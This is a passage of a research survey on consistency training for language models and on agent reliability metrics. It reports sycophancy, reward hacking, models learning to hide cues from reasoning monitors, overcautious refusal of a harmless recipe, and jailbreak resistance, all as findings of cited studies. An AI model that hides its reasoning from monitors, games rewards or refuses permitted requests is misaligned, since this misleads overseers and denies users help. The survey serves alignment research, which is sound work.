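| PuzzleVQA | 76.1 / 16.3 | 75.3 / 0.6 | 76.6 / 3.4 |
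| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3 / 12.5 | 30.8 / 3.3 | 31.8 / 2.5 |

The simple sum almost eliminated mismatches on three of the five benchmarks, but it was less accurate than CORA on all five and less accurate than training without a consistency reward on three. Cao and colleagues attribute this to differences in consistency dominating the update late in training, when answers within a group differ little in correctness. The cancellation of λ has the same effect.

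CORA's accuracy gains came with many more consistent errors on MathVision. Cao and colleagues sorted the responses into four groups (in percent).

| | Correct, consistent | Wrong, consistent | Correct, inconsistent | Wrong, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency reward | 9.1 | 30.2 | 1.5 | 59.2 |
| CORA | 15.5 | 53.8 | 1.0 | 29.8 |

Consistent errors rose by almost four times as much as consistent correct answers. The share of consistent responses that were correct barely changed (23% before and 22% after), so consistency was no better a sign of correctness than before. Accuracy rose because there were fewer inconsistent responses, nearly all of which had been wrong. The inconsistency rates in this table are far higher than the 15.8% and 8.3% given earlier, perhaps because those rates exclude responses without an extractable answer. The change was more favourable on PuzzleVQA,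 where consistent correct answers rose by 11.0 points and consistent errors by 1.7.

Across the four models and five benchmarks, CORA improved accuracy in 15 of 20 comparisons. But with Qwen2-VL-2B on MathVision, accuracy fell from 15.4% to 11.7% and inconsistency rose. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models' reasoning is often too incomplete for a consistency reward to improve. They did not test a version that counts the classifier's reward only for correct answers, so it is unclear whether that would keep the accuracy gains without the additional consistent errors.

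### Does the reasoning produce the answer?

Even perfect agreement between reasoning and answer does not show that the reasoning caused the answer. A model could recognize the answer from an image and then write an explanation that fits it, and CORA's classifier would accept the response. ACRE's test is somewhat stricter because it keeps the reasoning fixed while shuffling the options. But the model still has the question and the image, so it could solve the problem again without using the reasoning and earn the full reward.

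A more direct test would alter the model's reasoning. On the jacket question, a researcher could replace "80 divided by 0.8" with "80 times 1.2" and see whether the answer changes from €100 to €96. A change would show that the answer depends on the reasoning. If the model still answered €100, it might have ignored the reasoning or corrected it.

This uncertainty largely disappears if the model writes its reasoning as a program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *CC-LEARN* to train a model on groups of similar questions, which they call cohorts.

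### One program for six questions

To build a cohort, a language model replaces the details of a question with placeholders. For example, "Are Control Room and Meeting Resistance both documentary films that involve Iraq?" becomes "Are Film1 and Film2 both DocumentaryType films that involve LocationX?" Llama-3.3-70B then fills in the placeholders to make five new questions, and three large models cross-check the answers. Ye and colleagues built cohorts from 5,000 questions in five datasets.

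The trained model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, receives the template, the names of the placeholders and the answer options, but not the details. It writes a short Python function that can look up facts by sending another model simple questions, such as whether Film1 is a documentary. The same function runs on all six questions. The correct answers can differ within a cohort, so the method requires a consistent procedure rather than a consistent answer.

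The model that supplies the facts is meant to answer "idk" to any question that needs several steps, so that the program cannot pass the whole problem to it. This filter is imprecise. It rejected 72% of the original multi-step questions, but also 46% of a set of simple questions.

The reward is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.2 for each correct answer, up to 1.2 |
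| Use of lookups | −0.6 for none, 0 for one, +0.6 for more than one |
| Rejected lookups | −0.1 for each question on which a lookup is rejected |

In the cohort version, the accuracy part of the reward is zero unless at least four of the six answers are correct. A program with several accepted lookups and three correct answers earns 1.2 in the ordinary version but 0.6 in the cohort version. A fourth correct answer raises both totals to 1.4, adding 0.2 in the ordinary version and 0.8 in the cohort version.

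A program can still earn reward without reasoning correctly. If it gets all six answers wrong, it can earn 0.6 for its lookups. Also, all the questions in a cohort may have the same correct answer. In one example from Ye and colleagues' prompt for writing new questions, every answer is "yes". A program that made two lookups, ignored the results and returned "yes" would earn the maximum of 1.8 on that cohort.

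Requiring four correct answers rather than six allows for errors in the answer key. Human annotators checked a sample of 150 generated questions and found that 92% had the right label. If errors are independent, about a third of cohorts contain at least one wrong label, so requiring six correct answers would often deny a sound program the accuracy reward.

Ye and colleagues tested on 500 cohorts from each dataset. The table gives the percentage of cohorts on which a program answered at least five of the six questions correctly. The supervised model learned from example programs, and the other three used reinforcement learning.

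| Dataset | Supervised | Original questions only | Cohorts, ordinary reward | Cohorts, four-correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 14.4 | 19.4 | 20.8 | 22.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 24.2 | 28.6 | 30.6 | 30.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.0 | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.8 |
| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| HotpotQA | 27.8 | 27.6 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| Average | 19.5 | 22.2 | 23.0 | 23.5 |

With the four-correct rule, the model beat the supervised model on all five datasets, by an average of 4.0 points. When the test required only four correct answers, it gained 4 to 10 points on four datasets and lost 1 point on HotpotQA. The comparison is uneven because the supervised model learned from only 500 programs.

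Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. Training on the original questions alone provided 2.6 of the 4.0 points. Adding the variants contributed another 0.8, and the four-correct rule contributed 0.6. Each result has a margin of error of about 2 to 4 points, so the last two gains could be due to chance. Better lookups made a larger difference. When a 32-billion-parameter model supplied the facts during training and testing, the score rose from 7.8% to 15.4% on StrategyQA and from 29.0% to 42.8% on HotpotQA.

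### Judging a pair in both orders

Developers also use language models as judges that compare two responses and choose the better one. These judges often have position bias, which means their verdict changes when the responses swap places. In Meta's *J1* project, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges by giving them a reward of 1 only if they chose the better response in both orders.

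The reward requires knowing the correct verdict for each pair of responses. The researchers obtained these verdicts without human labels by using pairs in which one response should be worse. For mathematics, the worse response has a wrong answer. For ordinary requests, a model writes the worse response by answering an altered version of the request.

Even a judge that cannot tell which response is better has an incentive to be consistent. It could follow one of three strategies:

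| Strategy | Average reward, each order separately | Average reward, both orders required |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the response shown first | 0.5 | 0 |
| Choose at random each time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Guess one response and choose it in both orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The both-orders reward favours consistent guesses, even though half of them will be wrong in both orders. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on PPE Correctness, a benchmark with verifiable answers, fit this pattern. Both judges saw every training pair in both orders. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the two columns before it.

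| Reward | Accuracy in one order | Right in both | Verdict flips | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each order separately | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 24.1 |
| Both orders required | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 27.4 |

Rewarding the judge only when its verdict was correct in both orders reduced flips by 8.1 points. Of these, 4.8 points became verdicts that were right in both orders and 3.3 became verdicts that were wrong in both, even though consistent errors received no reward. Accuracy in a single order hardly changed, so the reward made the judge less sensitive to position without making it much better at recognizing the better response.

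Whitehouse and colleagues got a better result by having a judge score each response separately, which rules out position bias. Trained on the same pairs, this judge scored the better response higher in 53.8% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in 9.4%. On a 2026 poster about the project, they report a similar advantage for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It ranked 69.3% of pairs correctly when it scored responses separately, and 65.2% correctly in both orders when it compared them directly.

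### Judges trained without known verdicts

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, replaced the known verdict with an estimate based on the judge's own votes. The judge evaluates each pair eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 for response A or +1 for response B. The label is the sign of

(average of current verdicts) + (average of earlier labels for the same pair)

If six of the eight verdicts favour A, the current average is −0.5. If all the earlier labels favoured B, their average is +1, so the label is still B. Verdicts that match the label earn +1 and the others earn −1. If the two averages sum to zero, no verdict earns a reward.

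A verdict that matches the estimated label earns another 0.1 if its written critique is among the most similar to the other critiques. As in the conditional designs, the bonus requires a correct verdict, but here the estimated label alone determines correctness, so the method rewards consistent errors when that label is wrong. The earlier labels make temporary swings less harmful, but they can also preserve a mistake, because if they all agree, even a unanimous vote against them only brings the sum to zero.

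The labels were right for 80.3% of pairs at the start of training and 91.5% after 320 steps. The wrong labels seem to have done little harm, since removing those examples only changed average accuracy on five benchmarks from 73.5% to 73.3%. The table compares that average with those of other training methods for two sizes of Qwen3.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
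| Reinforcement learning with human labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| TTRL | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

ConsistRM also reduced position bias. On RewardBench, Qwen3-4B judged 69.7% of pairs correctly in both orders before training, 71.4% after training with human labels and 74.2% after ConsistRM.

These results do not show that estimated labels are better than human ones. Without the critique bonus, ConsistRM was about as accurate as training with human labels, and Liang and colleagues did not test the bonus with human labels. They also used human labels to remove training pairs that the model already judged correctly in all eight attempts. A developer without human labels could not repeat that step or check whether the estimated labels were becoming more accurate.

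## Consistency training against misleading prompts

Sycophancy can start with a misleading cue, such as the remark "I think it's €96" after the jacket question. The methods in this section train a model to answer as it would if the cue were absent. They pair a clean prompt, which contains only the question, with a wrapped prompt, which adds the cue. The model's behaviour on the clean prompt is the target for its behaviour on the wrapped one, so the two prompts have different roles, unlike a pair of paraphrases.

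### Imitating the answer to the clean prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a supervised method known as BCT. The model first answers the clean prompt x. Training then makes that response, y, more likely when the model receives the wrapped prompt x′, by minimizing

−log π(y | x′)

On the jacket question, the model would learn to reproduce its own solution ending in €100 even when the user suggests €96. The method doesn't need known correct answers, because the model writes its own training targets.

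Chua and colleagues tested nine kinds of biased reasoning and found that training a model to resist one of them also reduced the other eight. This is useful because developers can't list every misleading remark in advance. However, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) needs a version of the prompt without the bias, and some biases can't be removed from a prompt. For example, a multiple-choice question always lists its options in some order.

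### Matching outputs or activations

At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that works inside the network. Activation consistency training (ACT) compares the model's activations, the intermediate values that each layer computes. If h(x′) stands for the activations on the wrapped prompt and h₀(x) for those of the original model on the clean prompt, ACT minimizes the average of

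‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Training on every token position made the model's behaviour diverge.

A test without training suggested that this could work. Copying the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped prompt raised the share of questions on which it avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Copying them at only one layer raised it to 65%.

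They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions where the user preferred a wrong answer, and tested them on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well, and BCT did not lower accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. Supervised training on responses from an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did worse than BCT on both measures for every model, except that the two methods tied on sycophancy for the smallest, so fresh training responses seem to matter. BCT and ACT also made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's refusals. BCT helped more, but Irpan, Turner and colleagues note in a post about the work that ACT rarely made a model refuse harmless requests.

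The two methods changed Gemma 3 4B in different ways. During BCT, the activations on the two prompts moved further apart even as the outputs became more alike. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), Gautam, Shah and colleagues extended the comparison to include AttCT, a method that matches attention patterns, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They found that the best method depends on where the misleading text appears. If an attacker writes the first words of the model's response, the activations on the prompt itself don't change. Methods that compare prompt activations then have no difference to reduce, but BCT still works.

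Training against one problem can also worsen another. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep a model calm and engaged after users repeatedly rejected its answers, but the model became worse at refusing jailbreaks, where staying engaged is the wrong response.

### Training on the model's own responses

BCT trains only on text that the model wrote without the cue. If the trained model still starts a response to the wrapped prompt with "€96 sounds right, because", it has had no practice in recovering, since that opening never appears in the targets. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto et al., 2026) argues that fixed targets lead the model to memorize surface wording, which generalizes poorly and damages other abilities.

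Their method, OPCT, trains on responses that the current model writes to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, sees the clean prompt and computes the probability of each token in those responses. For token t, the training signal is

δₜ = log π(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the model being trained and π₀ is the teacher. Training makes a token less likely if δₜ is positive, which means that the model favours it more than the teacher does.

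For example, suppose that when the model is about to write the price, it gives €96 a probability of 60% and €100 a probability of 40% with the cue, while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%. The signal δₜ is log(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.10 for €96 and log(0.4/0.8) ≈ −0.69 for €100, so training moves probability from €96 to €100. The average of δₜ over the model's own samples is 0.38, which is the KL divergence from the teacher at that position, and it reaches zero when the two distributions match. Every token gets its own signal, whereas the rewards in earlier sections usually give one number to a whole response.

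Han and colleagues compared OPCT with supervised training on three safety measures, using three models for each. The models came from the Qwen3, Nemotron, gpt-oss and Llama families and had 4 to 30 billion parameters.

The sycophancy experiment used MMLU questions with a remark promoting a wrong answer. The untrained models chose that answer 15.4% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% after supervised training and 8.1% after OPCT. Some of these errors were not sycophancy, because the models sometimes choose the same wrong answer without the remark. The remark itself raised the rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points after OPCT, about half as much as after supervised training. However, the test questions had the same format as the training questions, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the result would carry over to other kinds of conversation.

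OPCT and supervised training performed similarly against a fixed set of jailbreak attacks. OPCT was more robust when an attacking model could adapt to its target. The size of this advantage is unclear because the paper's abstract gives the supervised models' average defence rate as 87%, while its results section implies about 95%.

The third measure was safety awareness, the ability to warn about a hazard the user has not mentioned. Here the extra text is helpful, so only the teacher gets it. In one example, the user asks for a recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, and the teacher is told that small children should not eat them uncut. On test questions from areas of safety that the training had not covered, OPCT did better than supervised training on two of the three models and equally well on the third. But the model can learn too much caution. In the cherry tomato example,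 the trained model declined to give a recipe, although the teacher had been told not to refuse. On harmless questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

OPCT also preserved other abilities better than supervised training did. After sycophancy training, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 percentage points on three general benchmarks with supervised training, but at most about 7 with OPCT. Supervised training does not always cause such large losses. BCT did not lower MMLU accuracy in Irpan and colleagues' experiments, so some of OPCT's advantage may depend on the model or the training settings. Han and colleagues did not compare OPCT with RL that rewards correct answers.

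### Matching how often the model follows the cue

OPCT still compares whole responses. Rate Matching Consistency Training (RMCT), by Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, compares only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. For sycophancy, the behaviour is giving the answer that the cue suggests. For each question, the model writes N responses to the wrapped prompt and N to the clean one. Let T be 1 if a response gives the suggested answer and 0 otherwise, and let p and p₀ be the averages of T with and without the cue. Each response to the wrapped prompt earns

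r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

The formula comes from minimizing half the squared gap, ½(p − p₀)², whose slope with respect to p is p − p₀. To raise p, reinforcement learning would weight each response by T − p. Multiplying this weight by the slope and reversing the sign gives the reward (p₀ − p)(T − p), which closes the gap.

Suppose the model answers €96 in 60% of responses with the cue and 20% without it. Each €96 answer then gets a reward of −0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16, and every other answer gets −0.4 × (−0.6) = +0.24. The next table shows how the rewards change with p if p₀ stays at 20%.

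| Rate of €96 with the cue | Reward for €96 | Reward for another answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.24 |
| 30% | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | +0.09 | −0.01 |

If the model answers €96 too rarely, the reward pushes it back towards doing so 20% of the time. RMCT therefore leaves in place the errors the model would have made anyway. It also doesn't check whether the other answers are correct, so €90 gets the same reward as €100.

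Imran and colleagues put the responses to both prompts in one GRPO group and add a KL penalty. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the size of the gap cancels out. A difference between 21% and 20% would then produce as strong an update as one between 60% and 20%, even though the smaller difference could easily be due to chance. Using many responses reduces gaps due to chance, and they set N to 128.

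Matching the rates also doesn't make the model give the same answer every time. If it answers €96 20% of the time both with and without the cue, one response to each prompt would still switch from another answer to €96 in 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2), and away from €96 equally often. Before training, 48% of pairs would switch to €96 and 8% would switch away. Imran and colleagues sampled one response to each prompt and measured sycophancy by how often the answer switched towards the cue, so some of the switches they counted were due to randomness.

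Because RMCT compares rates, it doesn't need a clean prompt. To train a model to be consistent across orderings of multiple-choice options, a designer could use the average rate across all orderings as the target. Imran and colleagues suggest this kind of target, but their experiments always used a clean prompt.

### Keeping the cue visible in the reasoning

The main reason for leaving the rest of the response alone is to keep the model's reasoning useful for monitoring. A person or program that reads the reasoning can notice a sentence such as "The user thinks it's €96, so I'll go with that." BCT trains against such sentences, because a response to the clean prompt has no cue to mention. It also trains against sentences a reader would hope to see, such as "The user thinks it's €96, but 80 divided by 0.8 is 100." The model may learn to stop mentioning cues faster than it learns to stop following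 them, which Imran and colleagues call obfuscation.

RMCT's reward depends only on the final answer, so two responses that end in €100 get the same reward whether or not they mention the user's suggestion. The reward therefore doesn't directly discourage mentioning the suggestion, but if nearly all the responses that mention it also follow it, penalizing the suggested answer will make mentions rarer too.

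Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gpt-oss-20b on questions that included an argument for a wrong answer, then tested six kinds of cue on difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam. BCT reduced answer switches more than RMCT did on the cue used in training. On the five new kinds, the two methods were about equally effective for Llama, but only RMCT produced a significant average reduction for gpt-oss-20b, mainly because BCT made that model more sycophantic in the only multi-turn type of test.

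The researchers then checked how often the models mentioned the cue when they had switched to the suggested answer. BCT made mentions much rarer in both models, for the trained cue and on average across the new ones. RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any new cue, and it made gpt-oss-20b mention new cues more often on average. However, it also made gpt-oss-20b mention the trained cue less often.

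Training changes which answers the model switches, which complicates comparisons with the original model. If BCT mostly corrected the cases where the model had openly discussed the cue, the remaining switches would contain fewer mentions of it even if the model had not learned to hide anything. The measure also counts any reference to the cue's content, including arguments against it, not only admissions that the cue affected the answer. Still, the difference between BCT and RMCT is good evidence that the choice of training target affects what the reasoning reveals.

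RMCT needed 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. But those 64 questions required 16,384 responses, so RMCT uses less data but more computation.

### Models that already misbehave

All these methods assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Africa and Mani tested what happens when it doesn't. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, they trained 108 models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways:

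- Sycophantic models confirmed wrong answers to arithmetic problems.
- Reward-hacking models cheated on tasks, for example by writing code that worked only for the known tests.
- Models with emergent misalignment learned from risky financial advice and then gave harmful answers on other subjects.
- Models with a spurious correlation judged restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned ambiance.

The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training, none of which uses reinforcement learning. Five fine-tune the model on its own responses, and the other two are versions of BCT and ACT that minimize a difference between the clean and wrapped prompts. The table gives the average change in the misbehaviour rate, in percentage points, for the models with up to 20 billion parameters. The last row is a comparison in which the model trained on its own greedy responses without any consistency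 step.

| Method | Training target | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Most probable of three responses | −2.8 | 0.0 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | Best of three, chosen by a ranking model | −27.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | Answers that agree across formats | −2.0 | −1.4 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its draft | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 |
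| Self-rewarding | Response with the model's own score | −1.5 | −1.9 | +6.0 |
| BCT | Outputs on the clean prompt | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 |
| ACT | Activations on the clean prompt | −55.2 | −17.2 | +18.8 |
| Greedy self-training | One greedy response | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking fell on average with every method, while sycophancy rose with six of the seven. The spurious correlation showed no consistent pattern. Individual runs varied widely. With self-refinement, for instance, the change in sycophancy had a standard deviation of 16.8 points. Still, sycophancy fell in only a quarter of the 174 sycophancy runs.

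BCT and ACT may have greatly reduced reward hacking by damaging the models, since a model that can no longer write working code would also hack fewer rewards. The models' average MMLU scores were 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, close to the 25% expected from guessing, compared with about 52% after the other five methods. The paper's breakdown of MMLU scores by model does not match these averages, so the exact loss is uncertain.

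Africa and Mani's main explanation for the change in behaviour is distribution shift, meaning that the training responses as a whole differ from what the model normally writes. A method that generates several responses and trains on one of them could also change behaviour by selecting responses that are more or less misaligned than the others. If selection were the cause, high-scoring responses should be clearly more or less misaligned than low-scoring ones, but in most cases the rate of misbehaviour varied by less than 10 points across scores. Training on a single response with no selection also reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among up to 16.

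This explanation fits reward hacking better than sycophancy. Greedy self-training reduced reward hacking but barely changed sycophancy, so selection or revision probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy. The evidence for this is limited because only multi-view training differed significantly from greedy self-training in a direct comparison.

Africa and Mani also suggest that sycophancy grows because it is coherent, in that agreeing with the user is one simple strategy that works in every conversation. Cheating takes different forms in different tasks, so they think pressure to be consistent discourages it. The results at 70 billion parameters complicate this account, because reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by an average of 23.0 points. The researchers propose that larger models cheat more coherently, but ten runs with one seed each are not enough to test that.

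The sycophancy result appears to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who found that BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani reply that Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, which were usually not sycophantic on clean prompts, whereas their own models already were. Africa and Mani's published example fits this explanation poorly, because its clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no user answer to agree with. BCT and ACT may instead have damaged the models' arithmetic, leaving them less able to correct the user.

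With the five self-generated-response methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-trained version. Africa and Mani therefore recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and retesting the model afterwards. Their study gives no direct evidence about OPCT or RMCT, but both methods also copy the model's behaviour on the clean prompt, including any misbehaviour.

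### When the cue is right

An ordinary model also gets some clean prompts wrong. Suppose the model usually answers €96 to the jacket question and the user suggests the correct answer by adding, "I think it's €100". BCT trains the model to keep answering €96. If the cue raises the rate of €100 from 20% to 60%, RMCT gives each correct answer −0.16 and each wrong one +0.24. Neither method uses the right answer, so the arithmetic is the same as before. Majority-vote training similarly reinforces the majority answer when it is wrong.

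Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 questions. The cue suggested a wrong answer in about 80% of them. All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but they reduced how often the models followed correct suggestions by about as much. On questions that the models got wrong without a cue, the drop in following correct suggestions minus the drop in following wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points across the methods.

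The training data partly explain this. Gemma's answer to the clean prompt disagreed with the suggestion on 144 of the 239 questions where the suggestion was correct, so BCT trained it to reject correct suggestions on those 144. Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT targets that took the suggestion's correctness into account, but this mostly weakened resistance to wrong suggestions.

The training cues always came before the question, and the training worked much less well when a cue came after the answer options. When the cue was at the very end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. RMCT on Llama depended least on the cue's position. On Gemma, RMCT seemed to work in every position, but partly because the trained model favoured D, which it answered to 54% of questions without a cue. A model that favours D will ignore most suggestions of other letters. This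 is a mild version of the collapse seen with majority-vote rewards.

The cues in these experiments were unsupported opinions, but real users also provide facts, such as a corrected discount. If the clean prompts leave out such facts, training will teach the model to ignore them. Even an unsupported opinion can deserve attention when the person is more likely than the model to be right.

Ideally, the model would check a suggestion before accepting or rejecting it. For example, it could calculate that taking 20% off €96 leaves €76.80, while taking 20% off €100 leaves €80. Gupta and colleagues asked for a letter with no written reasoning, so their models had little opportunity to do this. Models that reason first might be better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but a reward for matching the clean answer doesn't encourage them to learn this, because the reward is the same whether they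 ignore the user or check the user's arithmetic.

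## Repeated success in multi-step agent tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a customer database or a computer's mouse and keyboard. Each tool's output becomes part of the prompt for the next step. If two runs of the same task differ in one early action, their later prompts also differ, and the runs can diverge further. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the choice between them can determine which customer record an agent opens, while in a chat response it might only change the wording.

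The number of steps in a task also affects how reliably an agent can repeat a success. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to process a jacket return, gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and cannot repair mistakes. It would complete the return in about 82% of runs but succeed eight times in a row only about 20% of the time. Real agents can correct some errors, but *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) notes that a wrong early tool call may become visible only many turns later.

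Tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues released in 2024, popularized pass^k for agents. Its tasks include changing flights for an airline and handling returns for a shop (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). The agent has to follow company rules, and it succeeds only if its changes to the database match the expected outcome. Another language model plays the customer (*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, 2026), so the customer's wording can vary between runs too.

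### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

If an agent succeeds in c of N runs of a task, the standard estimates are

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(N, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 7 successes in 10 runs, there are 120 ways to choose three runs. Of these, 35 contain only successes and one contains only failures, so pass^3 is about 0.29 and pass@3 about 0.99. Cubing the observed success rate would give 0.34 for pass^3. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

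They also derive the exact variance of the pass^k estimate for a task with true success rate ρ:

Σᵣ [C(k, r)·C(N − k, k − r) / C(N, k)]·(ρ^(2k−r) − ρ^(2k))

The sum is over r from 1 to k, where r is the number of runs that two sets of k runs share. Setting ρ to the observed 0.7 gives a standard error of about 0.22 for the pass^3 estimate of 0.29, so ten runs are too few to estimate pass^3 precisely on a single task. The standard error for pass@3 is only about 0.05.

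If every run succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero, which can be misleading when there are few runs. An agent with an 80% success rate succeeds three times in a row about half the time.

Averaging over many tasks reduces the uncertainty, but extra runs are not a substitute for extra tasks. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + q/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and q is the average of ρ(1 − ρ). More runs shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, about a third of the correct value. The larger figure applies to claims about similar tasks in general. For a claim about those 20 tasks alone, only the variation between runs counts, and the standard error is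 about 0.020.

Evaluators often describe the most capable models by the length of task they can complete. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. These 50% and 80% time horizons compare tasks of different lengths, not repeated runs of one task. A model with an 80% horizon of one hour could have a pass^8 on one-hour tasks anywhere from about 0.17, if it fails occasionally on every task like Model A earlier, to 0.80, if it always fails on the same fifth of them like Model B. Human time also differs from the number of steps at which an agent can go wrong, so *Beyond pass@1* (2026) records the expected number of tool calls separately from the estimated human time.

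### Why computer-use agents fail at tasks they can do

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. The paper considers three sources of variation: randomness during a run, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan. Most of its experiments used three runs per task.

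Three smaller models ran at temperature zero with batch-invariant software to reduce randomness. In another version, the agent also used the same plan in every run. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in all three runs.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2 | 16.6 | 21.9 |
| OpenCUA | 12.5 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2 | 20.5 | 16.9 |

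Removing sampling randomness helped two models and hurt the third. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that some randomness lets an agent adapt to small changes on the screen, but the two improvements do not fit that explanation well. Runs also still varied at temperature zero. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in 29.3% of single runs but solved only 16.6% of tasks in every run, and these figures would be equal if each task always had the same outcome. The remaining variation probably came from the desktop, such as a window opening a moment later.

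Larger models can also be sensitive to changes that should not matter. The researchers changed the wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone in two of the three runs. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every time fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a statistically significant drop. The share for GPT-5 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and the share for Kimi K2.5 hardly changed.

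Clearer instructions made a larger difference. In one task, a user asked the agent to "make Times New Roman the default font". GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but passing required changing it for all new documents. The researchers tried rewriting such instructions in advance, letting the agent retry after a failure, and giving it feedback before each retry. They also extracted plans from earlier successful and failed runs. The table again shows the percentage of tasks solved in all three runs.

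| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6 | 67.3 | 38.2 |
| Up to five retries | 55.7 | 66.8 | 49.6 |
| Up to five retries with feedback | 63.2 | 70.6 | 63.4 |
| Clarified instructions and a plan | 61.8 | 63.2 | 43.5 |
| Clarified instructions and a revised plan | 65.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 |

Claude and Kimi did best with retries and feedback, while GPT-5 did best with a revised plan. Claude was less reliable with plans than with clarified instructions alone, perhaps because it often worked through code, and the system that wrote the plans could not easily detect the code's effects.

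These gains are larger than an ordinary user could expect, because every method in the table except the first used information from the grader. The clarified instructions came from a model that had read the grader's code, and the retries depended on the grader to report each failure. The grader was also sometimes wrong. One user asked for five addresses, but the grader accepted only three. When the clarified instruction asked for three, successful runs rose from none to three out of three, even though the agent was no longer doing what the user had asked.

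### Does reinforcement learning make agents more dependable?

For questions with a single answer, RLVR mostly makes correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve. Milletarì and Kundu found a similar pattern in agents. They compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on 507 tasks from five business settings. The average success rate in each setting rose by between 3.9 points (retail) and 14.5 points (banking support). Pass@20 hardly changed, while the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 increased. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks but fell on 126, though many of these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

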